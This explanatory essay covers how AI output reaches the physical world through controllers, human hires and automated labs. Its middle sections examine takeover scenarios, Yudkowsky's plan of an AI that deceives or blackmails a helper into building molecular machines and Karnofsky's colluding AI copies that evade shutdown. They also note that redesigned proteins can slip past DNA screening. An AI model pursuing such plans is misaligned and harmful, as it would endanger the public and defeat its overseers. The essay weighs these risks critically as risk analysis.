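# The boundary between digital and physical action, and when it matters for AI risk

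## How a program's output becomes a physical effect

Some AI systems act on data, such as a chatbot that writes a reply, and others act on material things, such as a driverless car that carries someone across a city. Discussions of AI risk often rely on this distinction. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT seem safer by this measure because they mostly produce text, and it isn't obvious how text alone could harm anyone.

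Text has no effect until a person or another program reads it. A person may act on the text, while a program may treat it as a command and pass it to a machine. A digital action directly affects data, such as by sending a message, changing a file or making a payment. A physical action directly moves, heats, cuts, mixes or switches something material. An actuator links the two by turning a signal into motion or another physical change. Examples include a motor, a valve and a relay (a switch that an electric current opens and closes). The word "direct" is important in both definitions, as following one command from start to finish shows.

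### A pump that fills a tank

In a hypothetical town, a pump fills the water tank from a well, and a sensor measures the tank's level. Beside the pump is a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. Its set point, the level it is programmed to maintain, is 75 percent, and the tank is currently at that level. Someone at the water company has given an AI agent (an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools) access to the plant's network, and now asks it to have the tank fuller than usual by evening.

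The model outputs a line of text that names a tool for changing settings, an item (the tank's set point) and a value (90). The text has no effect by itself. An ordinary program that runs around the model checks that the line is a valid request and executes it. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on industrial controllers, calls this program the "runner". The runner then returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces its next line.

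The controller cannot interpret a text request, so another program has to translate it. *What is model context protocol?*, an article in Control Design, a trade magazine for machine builders, describes one current arrangement that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard format through which AI applications find and call outside tools. A request such as "Stop motor 3" arrives as structured text, and the translating program converts it into the address that the controller uses for that motor. Addresses differ between makes of controller, so the same pump command can be a named symbol on one and a numbered register (a slot in memory) on another.

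*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes translators of this kind for ten industrial protocols and reports tests of three. An engineer can set the translators to refuse all writes. The one for Modbus, a common and simple protocol, also rejects any number outside 0 to 65,535, the range a sixteen-bit register can hold, and a user can read a register back after a write to confirm the new value. All 480 runs of the ordinary tasks succeeded. But the pump and tank were simulated, and the researchers scripted the tool calls in advance instead of letting a language model choose them. The result therefore suggests that the translation works, but not that a model would make sensible requests. The Modbus range check only tests whether a value fits in the register, so it could accept one that makes the tank overflow.

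If the write succeeds, a number in the controller's memory changes from 75 to 90. No water has moved, and every step so far counts as digital action.

The next steps happen in a control loop, the repeated cycle in which a machine senses its state, computes a correction and acts on it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, describes the parts. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to the controller. The controller computes a command from the measurement and the set point, and the actuator carries out the command on the process. On its next pass, the controller reads a level of 75, which is below the set point of 90, and closes a relay. Current reaches the motor and the pump starts, which is the physical action. The level rises, the sensor sends a new reading on every pass, and at 90 the controller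 opens the relay again. If the agent requests the level, the reading returns along the same path and reaches the model as text.

Engineers call this a closed loop, because the output (the level) feeds back into the input. A pump on a timer runs in an open loop, pumping for an hour whether the tank is empty or full. In manual mode, a person switches the pump on and off. The effect of a bad command depends on the mode. If the set point is wrong in a closed loop, the controller reliably drives the tank toward the wrong level. If the timer in an open loop is set too long, the tank overflows because the pump doesn't respond to the level.

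A language model's delay does little harm here, because the model only changes the target and the controller does the rest. Control Design's figures are under 10 milliseconds for the loop at the machine and 10 to 100 milliseconds for the translation layer, and the model needs additional time to compose a request. Plants already use this arrangement. NIST describes nested loops, in which one loop supplies the set point for another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The agent acts in the outer loop, setting the target as an operator otherwise would.

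*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the example of picking up a glass to distinguish describing an action from performing it. A system may explain the grasp correctly and still be unable to estimate the glass's weight, detect the first slip or adjust its grip. Even a correct estimate may be useless for control if it comes too late. But engineers solved the corresponding problem for the pump long before language models existed, and any system that can write a number to its controller can use their solution.

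In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners in five other countries report that language models are used mostly in a company's business networks, some layers above the plant. Nearer the machines, they find mainly smaller predictive models that spot faults or forecast maintenance. The agencies also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such plants. The tank example therefore shows what is technically possible more than what water companies commonly do.

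According to the article in Control Design, there are also two safeguards: an AI agent can reach the machine only through the translation layer, and the controller can run its own safety checks on whatever it receives. The checks are sound engineering where someone has programmed them. The translation layer confines an agent only if it keeps to the tools its owners gave it. In *PLCBench*, the agent gets no translation layer and must work out how to communicate with the controller from the controller's responses, which is closer to the position of someone attacking a plant.

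### Three routes from software to matter

The agent at the water tank changed a number, and as a result a pump moved water. The agent's own action was digital, but it was also part of a physical action by a larger system that included the controller and the pump, and the definitions do not specify where to draw that system's boundary. Payments raise the same difficulty. When an agent pays a courier to carry a parcel across town, it changes two bank balances, and as a result a person delivers the parcel by bicycle. Even a robot arm's movement begins as numbers that a computer sends to its motors, so the plainest physical action by a machine has a digital stage. The useful differences between cases lie in what connects the data to the physical effect.

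A program's output can become a physical effect through a person, networked equipment or a robot. A human intermediary is someone who carries out a physical step because software asked, paid, persuaded or deceived them. Networked equipment includes pumps, heating systems, traffic signals and laboratory instruments. Much of it belongs to operational technology, the engineering term for the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from a firm's office systems. A robot is a machine built to sense its surroundings and move through them or handle things in them. General-purpose AI models increasingly control these machines.

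Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide agents' environments along similar lines. In a simulated environment, the agent works in a bounded space that its operators can often reset. In a mediated environment, it affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output, decide on it or act on it. In a physical environment, it affects objects without human mediation. This last category includes both networked machines and robots, and the examples at the top of the paper's scale are a fully autonomous humanoid and a controller of critical infrastructure. The two are worth separating because the infrastructure is already in place and each piece of it does a narrow job, while a general-purpose robot has to be built, bought and delivered before it can do anything, but may then do many jobs.

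Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale runs from E.0 to E.5 and combines the kind of environment with how much the agent can change there. Physical environments rank highest, but an agent with tightly limited powers in a physical environment rates E.3, while one with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment rates E.4, even though it never touches an object. They offer the ratings as rules of thumb that need checking sector by sector, so the exact numbers matter little. They also observe that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its surroundings and tools. For example, if the water company's agent lost access to the controller, it could only advise the operator, even though the model would be unchanged.

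### Narrow and broad meanings of "physical AI"

Physical AI here means AI that acts on the world directly through actuators, with no human intermediary. This follows the definition that Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson gave in 2026 when they announced Convergent Robotics, a research organisation for the safety of such systems. Their definition requires at least one physical actuator and some degree of autonomy, and it includes robots, drones, driverless vehicles and autonomous production systems. It explicitly excludes AI that acts through people. They contrast physical AI with digital intelligence, which acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

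Taken literally, that phrase excludes the pump, because no person acts between the agent's request and the movement of the water. One could reply that an agent with a pump is physical AI by their own definition. That seems right, but it means that a model crosses the boundary when an engineer grants it network access, even if the model itself doesn't change.

The Shanghai monograph, *Physical AI*, explicitly uses a broader definition. A system must observe physical conditions, intervene in them "through direct actuation or commands to controlled equipment", and use the outcome to guide its next action. Its parts don't need to share a single body. The monograph's examples include a traffic-management system that estimates congestion, changes signal timings and evaluates the resulting flow, and a learned controller that shapes the plasma in an experimental fusion machine. Simple feedback regulators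 are at the low end of the same continuum, because the monograph treats the difference between automation and physical AI as one of demonstrated capability.

A decade earlier, the security technologist Bruce Schneier went further, applying the ordinary idea of a robot, something that senses, thinks and acts, to the internet as a whole. In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (Schneier, 2016), he described phones, thermostats and street sensors as its eyes and ears, actuators in thermostats, cars and drones as its hands and feet, and the computers in between, many of them in distant data centres, as its brain. In his view, humanity has been building "a world-sized robot" piece by piece without noticing.

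As Schneier himself points out, his analogy is weak in one respect, because the connected machines have no single mind. Companies and governments control parts of the system, private people control small parts, and its behaviour results from millions of separate aims. The analogy therefore can't be used to predict what a particular AI system will do. It does show that an AI system looking for actuators may find them already installed. Unlike Alt and colleagues, who start from machines built to be intelligent, Schneier starts from the connections among machines that mostly are not intelligent.

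The definitions reflect a dispute about risk. Alt and colleagues hold that physical AI brings distinct dangers that work on language models will not address and that need their own research. Others argue that an AI system can do great harm without a body, because people and connected machines can carry out whatever physical steps its plans require. On that view, the arrival of capable robots changes the risk less than it seems to.

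### Five questions for comparing cases

A system's dangers depend less on whether it is digital or physical than on what it can change, whose consent it needs, how many places it can affect at once, whether anyone can undo the effect, and who can stop it.

A program's physical effects depend on the equipment it controls. The tank's agent can raise or lower the water level within the pump's limits, however well it writes poetry or software. Another of Schneier's pieces, *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, compares a crash that destroys a spreadsheet with a crash in a pacemaker. The software fault could be much the same in both cases, but the spreadsheet can be restored from a backup, whereas the pacemaker crash can kill the patient.

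The routes differ more sharply in whether someone can refuse. A courier can turn down a job or ask what is in the parcel, and a plan that needs ten couriers gives ten people that chance, though this protection weakens when each of them sees only a harmless fragment of the plan. A pump runs any command that passes the access controls and whatever checks an engineer programmed.

The number of places matters because software is easier to copy than machinery. But controllers name the same kind of pump differently, so a command written for one waterworks may not work at another. This inconsistency gives some accidental protection, which machines that all run the same software lack.

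The Shanghai monograph observes that physical systems generally lack an exact and inexpensive reset. An operator can restart a simulation from a saved state, but may be unable to recover a spilled chemical or a contaminated sample. The contrast with data is one of degree, so reversibility has to be judged case by case. A physical effect can be easier to reverse than a digital one. For example, an operator can drain an overfull tank in an hour, but nobody can recall a confidential file once strangers have copied it.

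A system's design partly determines who can stop it. NIST recommends that plants be able to step down from full automation to emergency operation, with people more involved, and then to fully manual operation. At the waterworks, this requires an employee who can reach the switch and still knows how to run the pump by hand. Schneier expected that people would be able to turn off small parts of his world-sized robot but never all of it. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a deployed fleet of robots may require someone to go to each warehouse, hospital and home where the machines are. They add that a permanent network connection would allow remote control but create security and privacy risks.

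## Could an AI without a body use a laboratory?

People who think an AI system could be dangerous without a body often use a biology laboratory as their example. The agent at the waterworks could move only as much water as the pump allowed, but living things copy themselves, so a small amount of dangerous biological material could have effects far beyond the laboratory. On this view, an AI system might need to get only one experiment done.

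### A plan that works by mail

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and has only an internet connection. The AI first learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design new ones that do particular jobs. It emails its designs to companies that turn them into biological material and deliver it by courier. Then it finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or deceive, and this person mixes the material as instructed. The proteins form a primitive molecular machine that responds to outside signals. The AI uses this machine to build better ones, until it can manufacture whatever it wants.

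Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week, which at a millionfold speed gives the AI more than 19,000 years of thinking time. He said he had made up the plan and might find a better one with that much time to think. So a critic who shows that one step fails hasn't shown that every plan fails. This also makes the argument hard to test, because a defender can replace any failed step with a better one that nobody has thought of yet.

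The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, has a page called *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* It compares an AI on a server to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might not need robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". They don't repeat the details of Yudkowsky's 2008 plan, in which the person who mixed the vials needed no training. Assistants in a working laboratory have skill and equipment, which makes the physical work more plausible, but they also know enough to ask what they are making.

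### An argument from numbers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, answered the objection that AIs have no bodies. His argument did not assume that AIs would be cleverer than people. He asked readers to imagine a large population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down human civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He argued that we should worry about such a population, and should therefore worry equally about a large population of AI systems that can do whatever a person can do from a computer.

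He expected the population to be large because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates, he calculated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money by trading, recruit human allies, operate military equipment remotely and acquire property where nobody could easily switch them off. They might then develop biological weapons, among other things.

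Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the copies would work together against people, and set aside the question of why they would. His argument doesn't require any particular biological plan to work, but it depends more on human help than Yudkowsky's does. Yudkowsky's AI has to deceive one person, while hundreds of millions of copies looking for servers and factories may need many allies, any of whom could go to the police. The extra copies also speed up thinking more than laboratory work, because cells grow at the same rate however many AIs are working.

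### Which premises carry the weight

Yudkowsky's original plan works only if all of the following hold:

1. The AI can design molecules that do what it intends, mostly by calculation.
2. A supplier will make them and send them to a person whom the AI has chosen.
3. This person will do the physical work without refusing or telling anyone.
4. The person has the skill and equipment to do the work correctly.
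5. The product works at the first attempt, or after a few quick ones.
6. The product is powerful enough for the AI to manage without the person afterwards.

Ordering DNA and hiring a helper are the most ordinary parts of the plan. Laboratories buy DNA by mail every day, and strangers hire one another online for small jobs. The plan depends far more on the quality of the design and on how soon the product works. If the AI can't predict how its molecules will behave, it has to learn from experiments, and each failure requires another delivery, several more days and another request to the helper. The plan then takes months instead of a week, which gives the supplier, the helper and the AI's own operators more time to notice something odd.

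The most speculative claim is that the product would free the AI from human help. Nobody has built the kind of molecular factory that Yudkowsky described. A dangerous natural organism would be a less exotic product and could kill a great many people, but it wouldn't run the power stations that the AI's computers depend on.

AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, tested part of the premise about design in 2020, when it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods do. Yudkowsky's one-week timeline began when a fast intelligence solved this problem. No molecular factory followed AlphaFold, because predicting the shape of one protein is much easier than designing a set of new proteins that work together as a machine. A defender of the argument can answer that AlphaFold isn't a mind and had no plan to carry out. That is fair, but it means the argument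 depends on an intelligence far beyond ours and gets little support from protein folding.

### Suppliers that check their orders

A supplier can refuse an order. Many companies that make DNA compare each requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real organisation with a plausible reason to buy. Several large manufacturers formed a consortium with common screening rules in 2009, the year after Yudkowsky's chapter appeared. Membership is voluntary, so the protection is limited by how well companies outside the consortium screen their orders.

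Comparing orders with a database works best against dangers that biologists already know. The proteins in Yudkowsky's plan would be new and may resemble nothing in the database. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that protein-design software could rewrite known harmful proteins so that some screening programs missed them. An update the team developed with suppliers caught most of the rewritten versions. Screening therefore has to keep improving as design software does. For a wholly new molecule, more depends on checking the customer, and an AI can't pass that check without a person or organisation that has a credible reason to order. Screening gives suppliers a chance to refuse an order, but it can't rule the plan out.

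### Skill that instructions don't convey

Even if the material arrives, someone still has to handle it well enough for the experiment to work, and critics of the scenario doubt that written instructions are enough. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological weapons, argues that laboratory skill includes muscle memory and a trained eye, which people acquire from a mentor at the bench and can't get by reading. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, argues in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that researchers have to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, which no textbook alone teaches.

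Language models have become good at written versions of that task. The same article reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult troubleshooting questions. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent. Novices who could consult a model scored 28 percent. That was higher than the experts' average but only about half of what the models scored alone, so a person can evidently have access to a capable model and still get much less help from it than it could give.

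Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to complete five tasks. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no language models, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

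The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result mainly by three core tasks, which together simulate how a laboratory makes a virus from a genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people with only the internet (6.6 percent). A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The language model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most visibly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent.

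Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that access to a model multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data fit a modest disadvantage as well as a large benefit, but they make a fourfold or tenfold benefit unlikely, at least for these novices and these models. The researchers also calculated that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the core tasks, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that none exists.

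The low success rate in both groups may be more informative than the comparison between them. Before the trial, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted that 27 percent of people with models and 12 percent of people without them would complete the core tasks. More than nine in ten failed, although they had a fully equipped laboratory, a stocked inventory and unlimited attempts within the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues didn't require anyone to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. A stranger whom an AI recruited online would have to do those things as well.

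### Bad hands or bad advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to check whether people in the trial knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it. They looked at the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces from a collection, a step that requires a computer and no manual skill. By the original count, 56 of the 77 people in the model group had requested the correct materials, but only 12 went on to succeed, so manual skill seemed to be the obstacle.

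But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people began their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, which is a respectable rate for beginners. This is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, it shifts much of the blame from the participants' lab work to the models' advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

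This matters for forecasts because AI advice can improve faster than people's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they respond better to badly worded questions. Better advice should raise the success rate, but only another laboratory trial can show by how much. It is hard to run such trials often enough to keep up with new models. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, a researcher who helped run the earlier trial wrote that developers launched four new leading models while it was under way. That trial cost 1.9 million dollars, and the researcher recommends running a new one about every six months.

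### Why the British findings look different

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, seems to have reached a more worrying result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. On a written task, the odds of producing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for people who used the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

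Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the teams measured. Novices with a model *could* succeed in the American trial too, where more than two thirds of them kept their cells alive, but so did more than half of the people without a model. We can therefore learn little about a model's contribution from someone's success with it until we know how similar people do without one, and the Institute's statement about laboratory work doesn't include that comparison.

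The link between heavy use and success is also ambiguous. Determination may lead people both to ask a model more questions and to succeed more often. Hong and colleagues found no clear link in their cell-growing task.

The figure of 4.7 is an odds ratio for writing a feasible plan, and it sounds larger than the change in success rates it implies. If one in five internet users wrote a feasible plan, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that slightly more than half of the model users did. That would still be a large effect, and the Institute has confirmed in a laboratory that some model-written plans work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a similarly large effect on biology tasks done at a computer, with novices who used models about four times as accurate as those who didn't. The studies agree more than their headline results suggest.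 Models help beginners a great deal with written work, but nobody has yet shown more than a modest and uncertain benefit when beginners do laboratory work.

How much this bears on Yudkowsky's scenario depends on who helps the AI. If the AI has to rely on strangers it can fool, the trial counts against the scenario, because most strangers would fail at anything more demanding than mixing two liquids. In the 2025 version, the assistants have a laboratory and would already have the missing skill. Trials on novices can't settle how much an AI could achieve with experts. The METR post calls for pilot studies of experts, but warns that they are harder to recruit and that their success is harder to define.

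The trial may also understate what an AI could do with an ordinary helper. The participants decided what to ask the models, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. An AI directing the project could ask for a photograph at every step. But Hong's participants had volunteered, knew what the work was for and were paid for two months of attendance. A deceived helper might lose patience after two failed attempts.

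### Experiments that can't be hurried

An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, as Yudkowsky imagines, would still have to wait for cells to divide. Participants in the trial who sent off DNA for sequencing could wait up to 24 hours for the result. In that time, such an AI could do as much thinking as a person would in more than 2,700 years.

The result of an experiment may not settle much. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a program searching for a construction can check each candidate almost instantly and at negligible cost, so it can generate huge numbers and keep the best. A biological test is slow and expensive, and it often gives only part of the answer. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (OpenAI, 2026) likewise describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments,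 ambiguous images and conflicting observations. AI's rapid progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to its progress in laboratory work.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that the outside world limits how fast anyone can innovate. This is partly why they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Some knowledge comes only from trying things in real conditions, and people have to do this slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In one of their examples, companies could expand driverless car services only as experience on the road showed that the cars were safe enough.

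Their argument applies only partly to a secret laboratory. Much of the delay they describe comes from caution: regulators want evidence, companies fear lawsuits, and ethics committees protect volunteers. Someone who wants to cause harm would skip these precautions but would still have to wait for cells to grow and interpret ambiguous results. These limits make Yudkowsky's one-week timeline implausible for any project that needs several rounds of experiments. They don't rule out a two-year project, and the danger of such a project depends on whether anyone notices it.

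The usual reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would need fewer experiments, because it would choose better ones and learn more from each. That is possible in principle, and researchers can measure it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to commit to the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria.

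The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though single-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. The researchers graded them against what the laboratory had decided, so an agent with a better idea than the scientists would have lost marks. Each agent also had only one try at each task. Even so, the leading models of autumn 2026 don't seem to have the experimental judgement that would let them skip most of the waiting.

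### Laboratories that take instructions from a model

In an automated laboratory, an AI would not need an unskilled helper to handle the materials. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described an early version of such a system, called Coscientist. It used the language model GPT-4 to search the web, plan two well-known types of chemical reaction and write the code for a robot that dispenses liquids. The reactions worked, though people still carried the sample plates from one instrument to another.

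By early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had connected GPT-5 to a much larger facility in Boston. Their aim was to make a standard fluorescent protein more cheaply, using the protein-making machinery of cells without the living cells. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* (2026) describes how the loop worked:

1. GPT-5 wrote a set of experiments as digital files.
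2. An ordinary program checked that each experiment was scientifically sound and that the machines could perform it.
3. Robotic arms and rails moved sample plates between dispensers, incubators and measuring instruments.
4. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next set.

People prepared, loaded and removed the materials. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, about 40 percent below the previous record of $698, and the yield rose by 27 percent.

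It is less clear how much of this was due to GPT-5. In Buntz (2026), *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty explains that people chose the problem, the goal and the limits within which GPT-5 designed the experiments. The biggest improvement came in the third step of the project, when the team gave the model internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Ginkgo's staff improved two of the main biological ingredients at the same time, so nobody can separate the model's contribution from the staff's.

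The project averaged one round a month over six months, which isn't fast even for a human team. The robots made it possible to test thousands of mixtures in each round, which suits a search among many recipes for one that is a little cheaper. Testing so many at once helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, as it often does when a researcher is trying to make something new work at all.

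Smaller robots need less support. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the control program for a commercial liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA. The first drafts contained errors, such as the wrong names for plastic plates, but when researchers showed the model each error message, it consistently corrected the mistake in one further attempt. All three real experiments then produced the intended DNA. A person still had to run the script and report what went wrong, but needed far less manual skill than the novices in Hong's trial.

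Robotic laboratories thus weaken the objection that laboratory work requires tacit skill more than any chatbot has, because the machine supplies the skill. They also replace technicians who might question what they were making and refuse to continue. The automatic check in the Ginkgo project could catch an experiment that made no sense or that the equipment couldn't perform, but a harmful experiment can pass both tests. Similarly, a harmful Modbus command can pass the range check.

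The company that owns the robots can still refuse to run an experiment. Ginkgo opened its laboratory to outside customers in March 2026, and according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (2026), a scientist can describe an experiment in plain language and immediately receive a price. An AI agent with access to a payment account could presumably make the same request. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group, told the magazine that drug companies are settling on a firm rule that a person reviews a model's output before it reaches any outside system that matters. Few of them depend on AI for lab work so far. In the Alliance's spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, only 1 percent saw AI delivering value in the wet lab.

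An AI trying to misuse such a laboratory would therefore face a harder task than deceiving one stranger with a few vials. It would have to get its order past a company that knows the customer, has the full description of the experiment and can stop the machines. That protection lasts only as long as someone at the company reads the orders, and a laboratory that sells speed and low prices has a reason to automate the review as well.

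## People hired by AI agents to act for them

Most errands take far less skill than laboratory work. Almost anyone can collect a parcel, photograph a shop front or hold a sign, so an AI agent only has to find someone and pay them. RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, lets agents do both. Within two weeks the company reported more than half a million registered workers. Far fewer had done a job for an agent, though nobody outside the company has been able to establish how many.

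### How an agent hires someone

Suppose a company's agent needs someone to collect a parcel from a post office. A developer first connects the agent to RentAHuman, either through the Model Context Protocol, which can also link agents to industrial equipment, or through an ordinary programming interface. Becher (2026) explains in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that the agent can then search a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them directly, or post a paid task, which the site calls a "bounty", and choose among the people who apply.

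The site holds the client's money in escrow while the worker does the job. The worker then uploads proof, typically a photograph marked with a time or place. If the agent accepts the proof, the site releases the payment. The client also pays an 18 percent fee on top of the task's price, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*.

The agent acts only digitally, and it sees only what the worker sends back. A photograph can show that a sign stood on a street corner, but not that it stayed there for an hour. This may be why clients ask for so much evidence. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks that were public at the end of May 2026. Clients asked for photographs in about 37 percent of them, video in 27 percent and something that identified the worker in 31 percent.

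### Many profiles, few finished jobs

In its first week, RentAHuman claimed 81,000 workers and only about 80 active agents, The News International reported in *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. It claimed 539,000 workers by 20 February and more than 800,000 by September. These are the company's own counts of profiles, which are free to create.

In March, Becher compared 590,000 workers with 11,300 active tasks, a ratio of about 50 to 1. The real ratio was probably far higher. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February, when the home page advertised 12,049 bounties, and found 303. Those listings had places for exactly 12,049 workers, because one request for social media followers might seek 500 people. So the figure of about 11,000 tasks that news outlets repeated was probably a count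 of places. There were roughly 1,800 profiles for every listing.

Finished jobs are harder to count. Tani put the total at more than 5,500 in March. In the February data, 37 of the 303 listings were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed that the client had hired nobody. Some clients may have got the work without paying. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The client gained a follower without accepting the application or paying. The preprint's counts of filled places are inconsistent, and even the highest, 295, is only about 2.4 percent of the places on offer.

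The German newspaper Die Zeit reached a harsher conclusion, according to *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, which sells AI tools. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, discovered that anyone could read RentAHuman's internal data without a password. He downloaded it in February and found that every profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates.

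Helm's finding doesn't quite prove that nobody had done a job. The site handles direct bookings and bounties separately, so someone who got work through a bounty may not have counted as booked. Some of Tani's 5,500 jobs may also date from after Helm's download. But Tani's figure has no independent support, and the February listings make it look high.

Reporters had little luck either. Reece Rogers of Wired offered his services at $5 an hour and heard from no agents, as The Decoder recounts in *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for work himself:

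- A task that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it brought no reply.
- An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.
- A job putting up flyers paid 50 cents each. Rogers took a taxi to collect them, learned on the way that the meeting point had changed, and then learned that the flyers weren't ready.

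After two days he had earned nothing. Plenty of other people were also willing to work, but few clients could choose a worker and give usable instructions. Futurism's *Meat Space* describes a $40 job collecting a parcel from a San Francisco post office that attracted 30 applicants and still hadn't been done two days later. In one exception, Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

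### Who posted the tasks

Software posted between about a tenth and a third of the tasks, depending on how one counts. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings came through the programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, and 204 through the ordinary website. This split is approximate, because people can use the programming interface and programs can operate the website. In YeckehZaare's later sample, the site labelled the client as an agent or bot in 72 of 779 tasks, or 9 percent, and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. Nobody had verified the labels. In February the site had labelled almost every client "human", including the clients for all 99 listings posted through the software channels.

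Some of the tasks look automated. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system paid people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address where a program could collect it. A coding assistant, or someone using its name, posted seven pieces of software and design work.

It is much harder to tell how many of these tasks an agent came up with by itself. The best-known example of an AI hiring people was a bot called Memeothy. According to Artificial Studio's account of the Die Zeit investigation, three people who had publicly claimed it hired them admitted they had approached it first, on the social network X. Rogers also found that people were closely supervising supposedly autonomous bots.

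Nobody has counted how many of the jobs were promotional. All the tasks Rogers tried turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups. Holding signs in public had become the site's typical job by the time Futurism published *Liberation Day*, which describes a man at Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing with a poster saying that an AI had hired him. YeckehZaare excluded 202 of the 981 listings in the May collection because they advertised something, offered services or didn't ask anyone to do anything.

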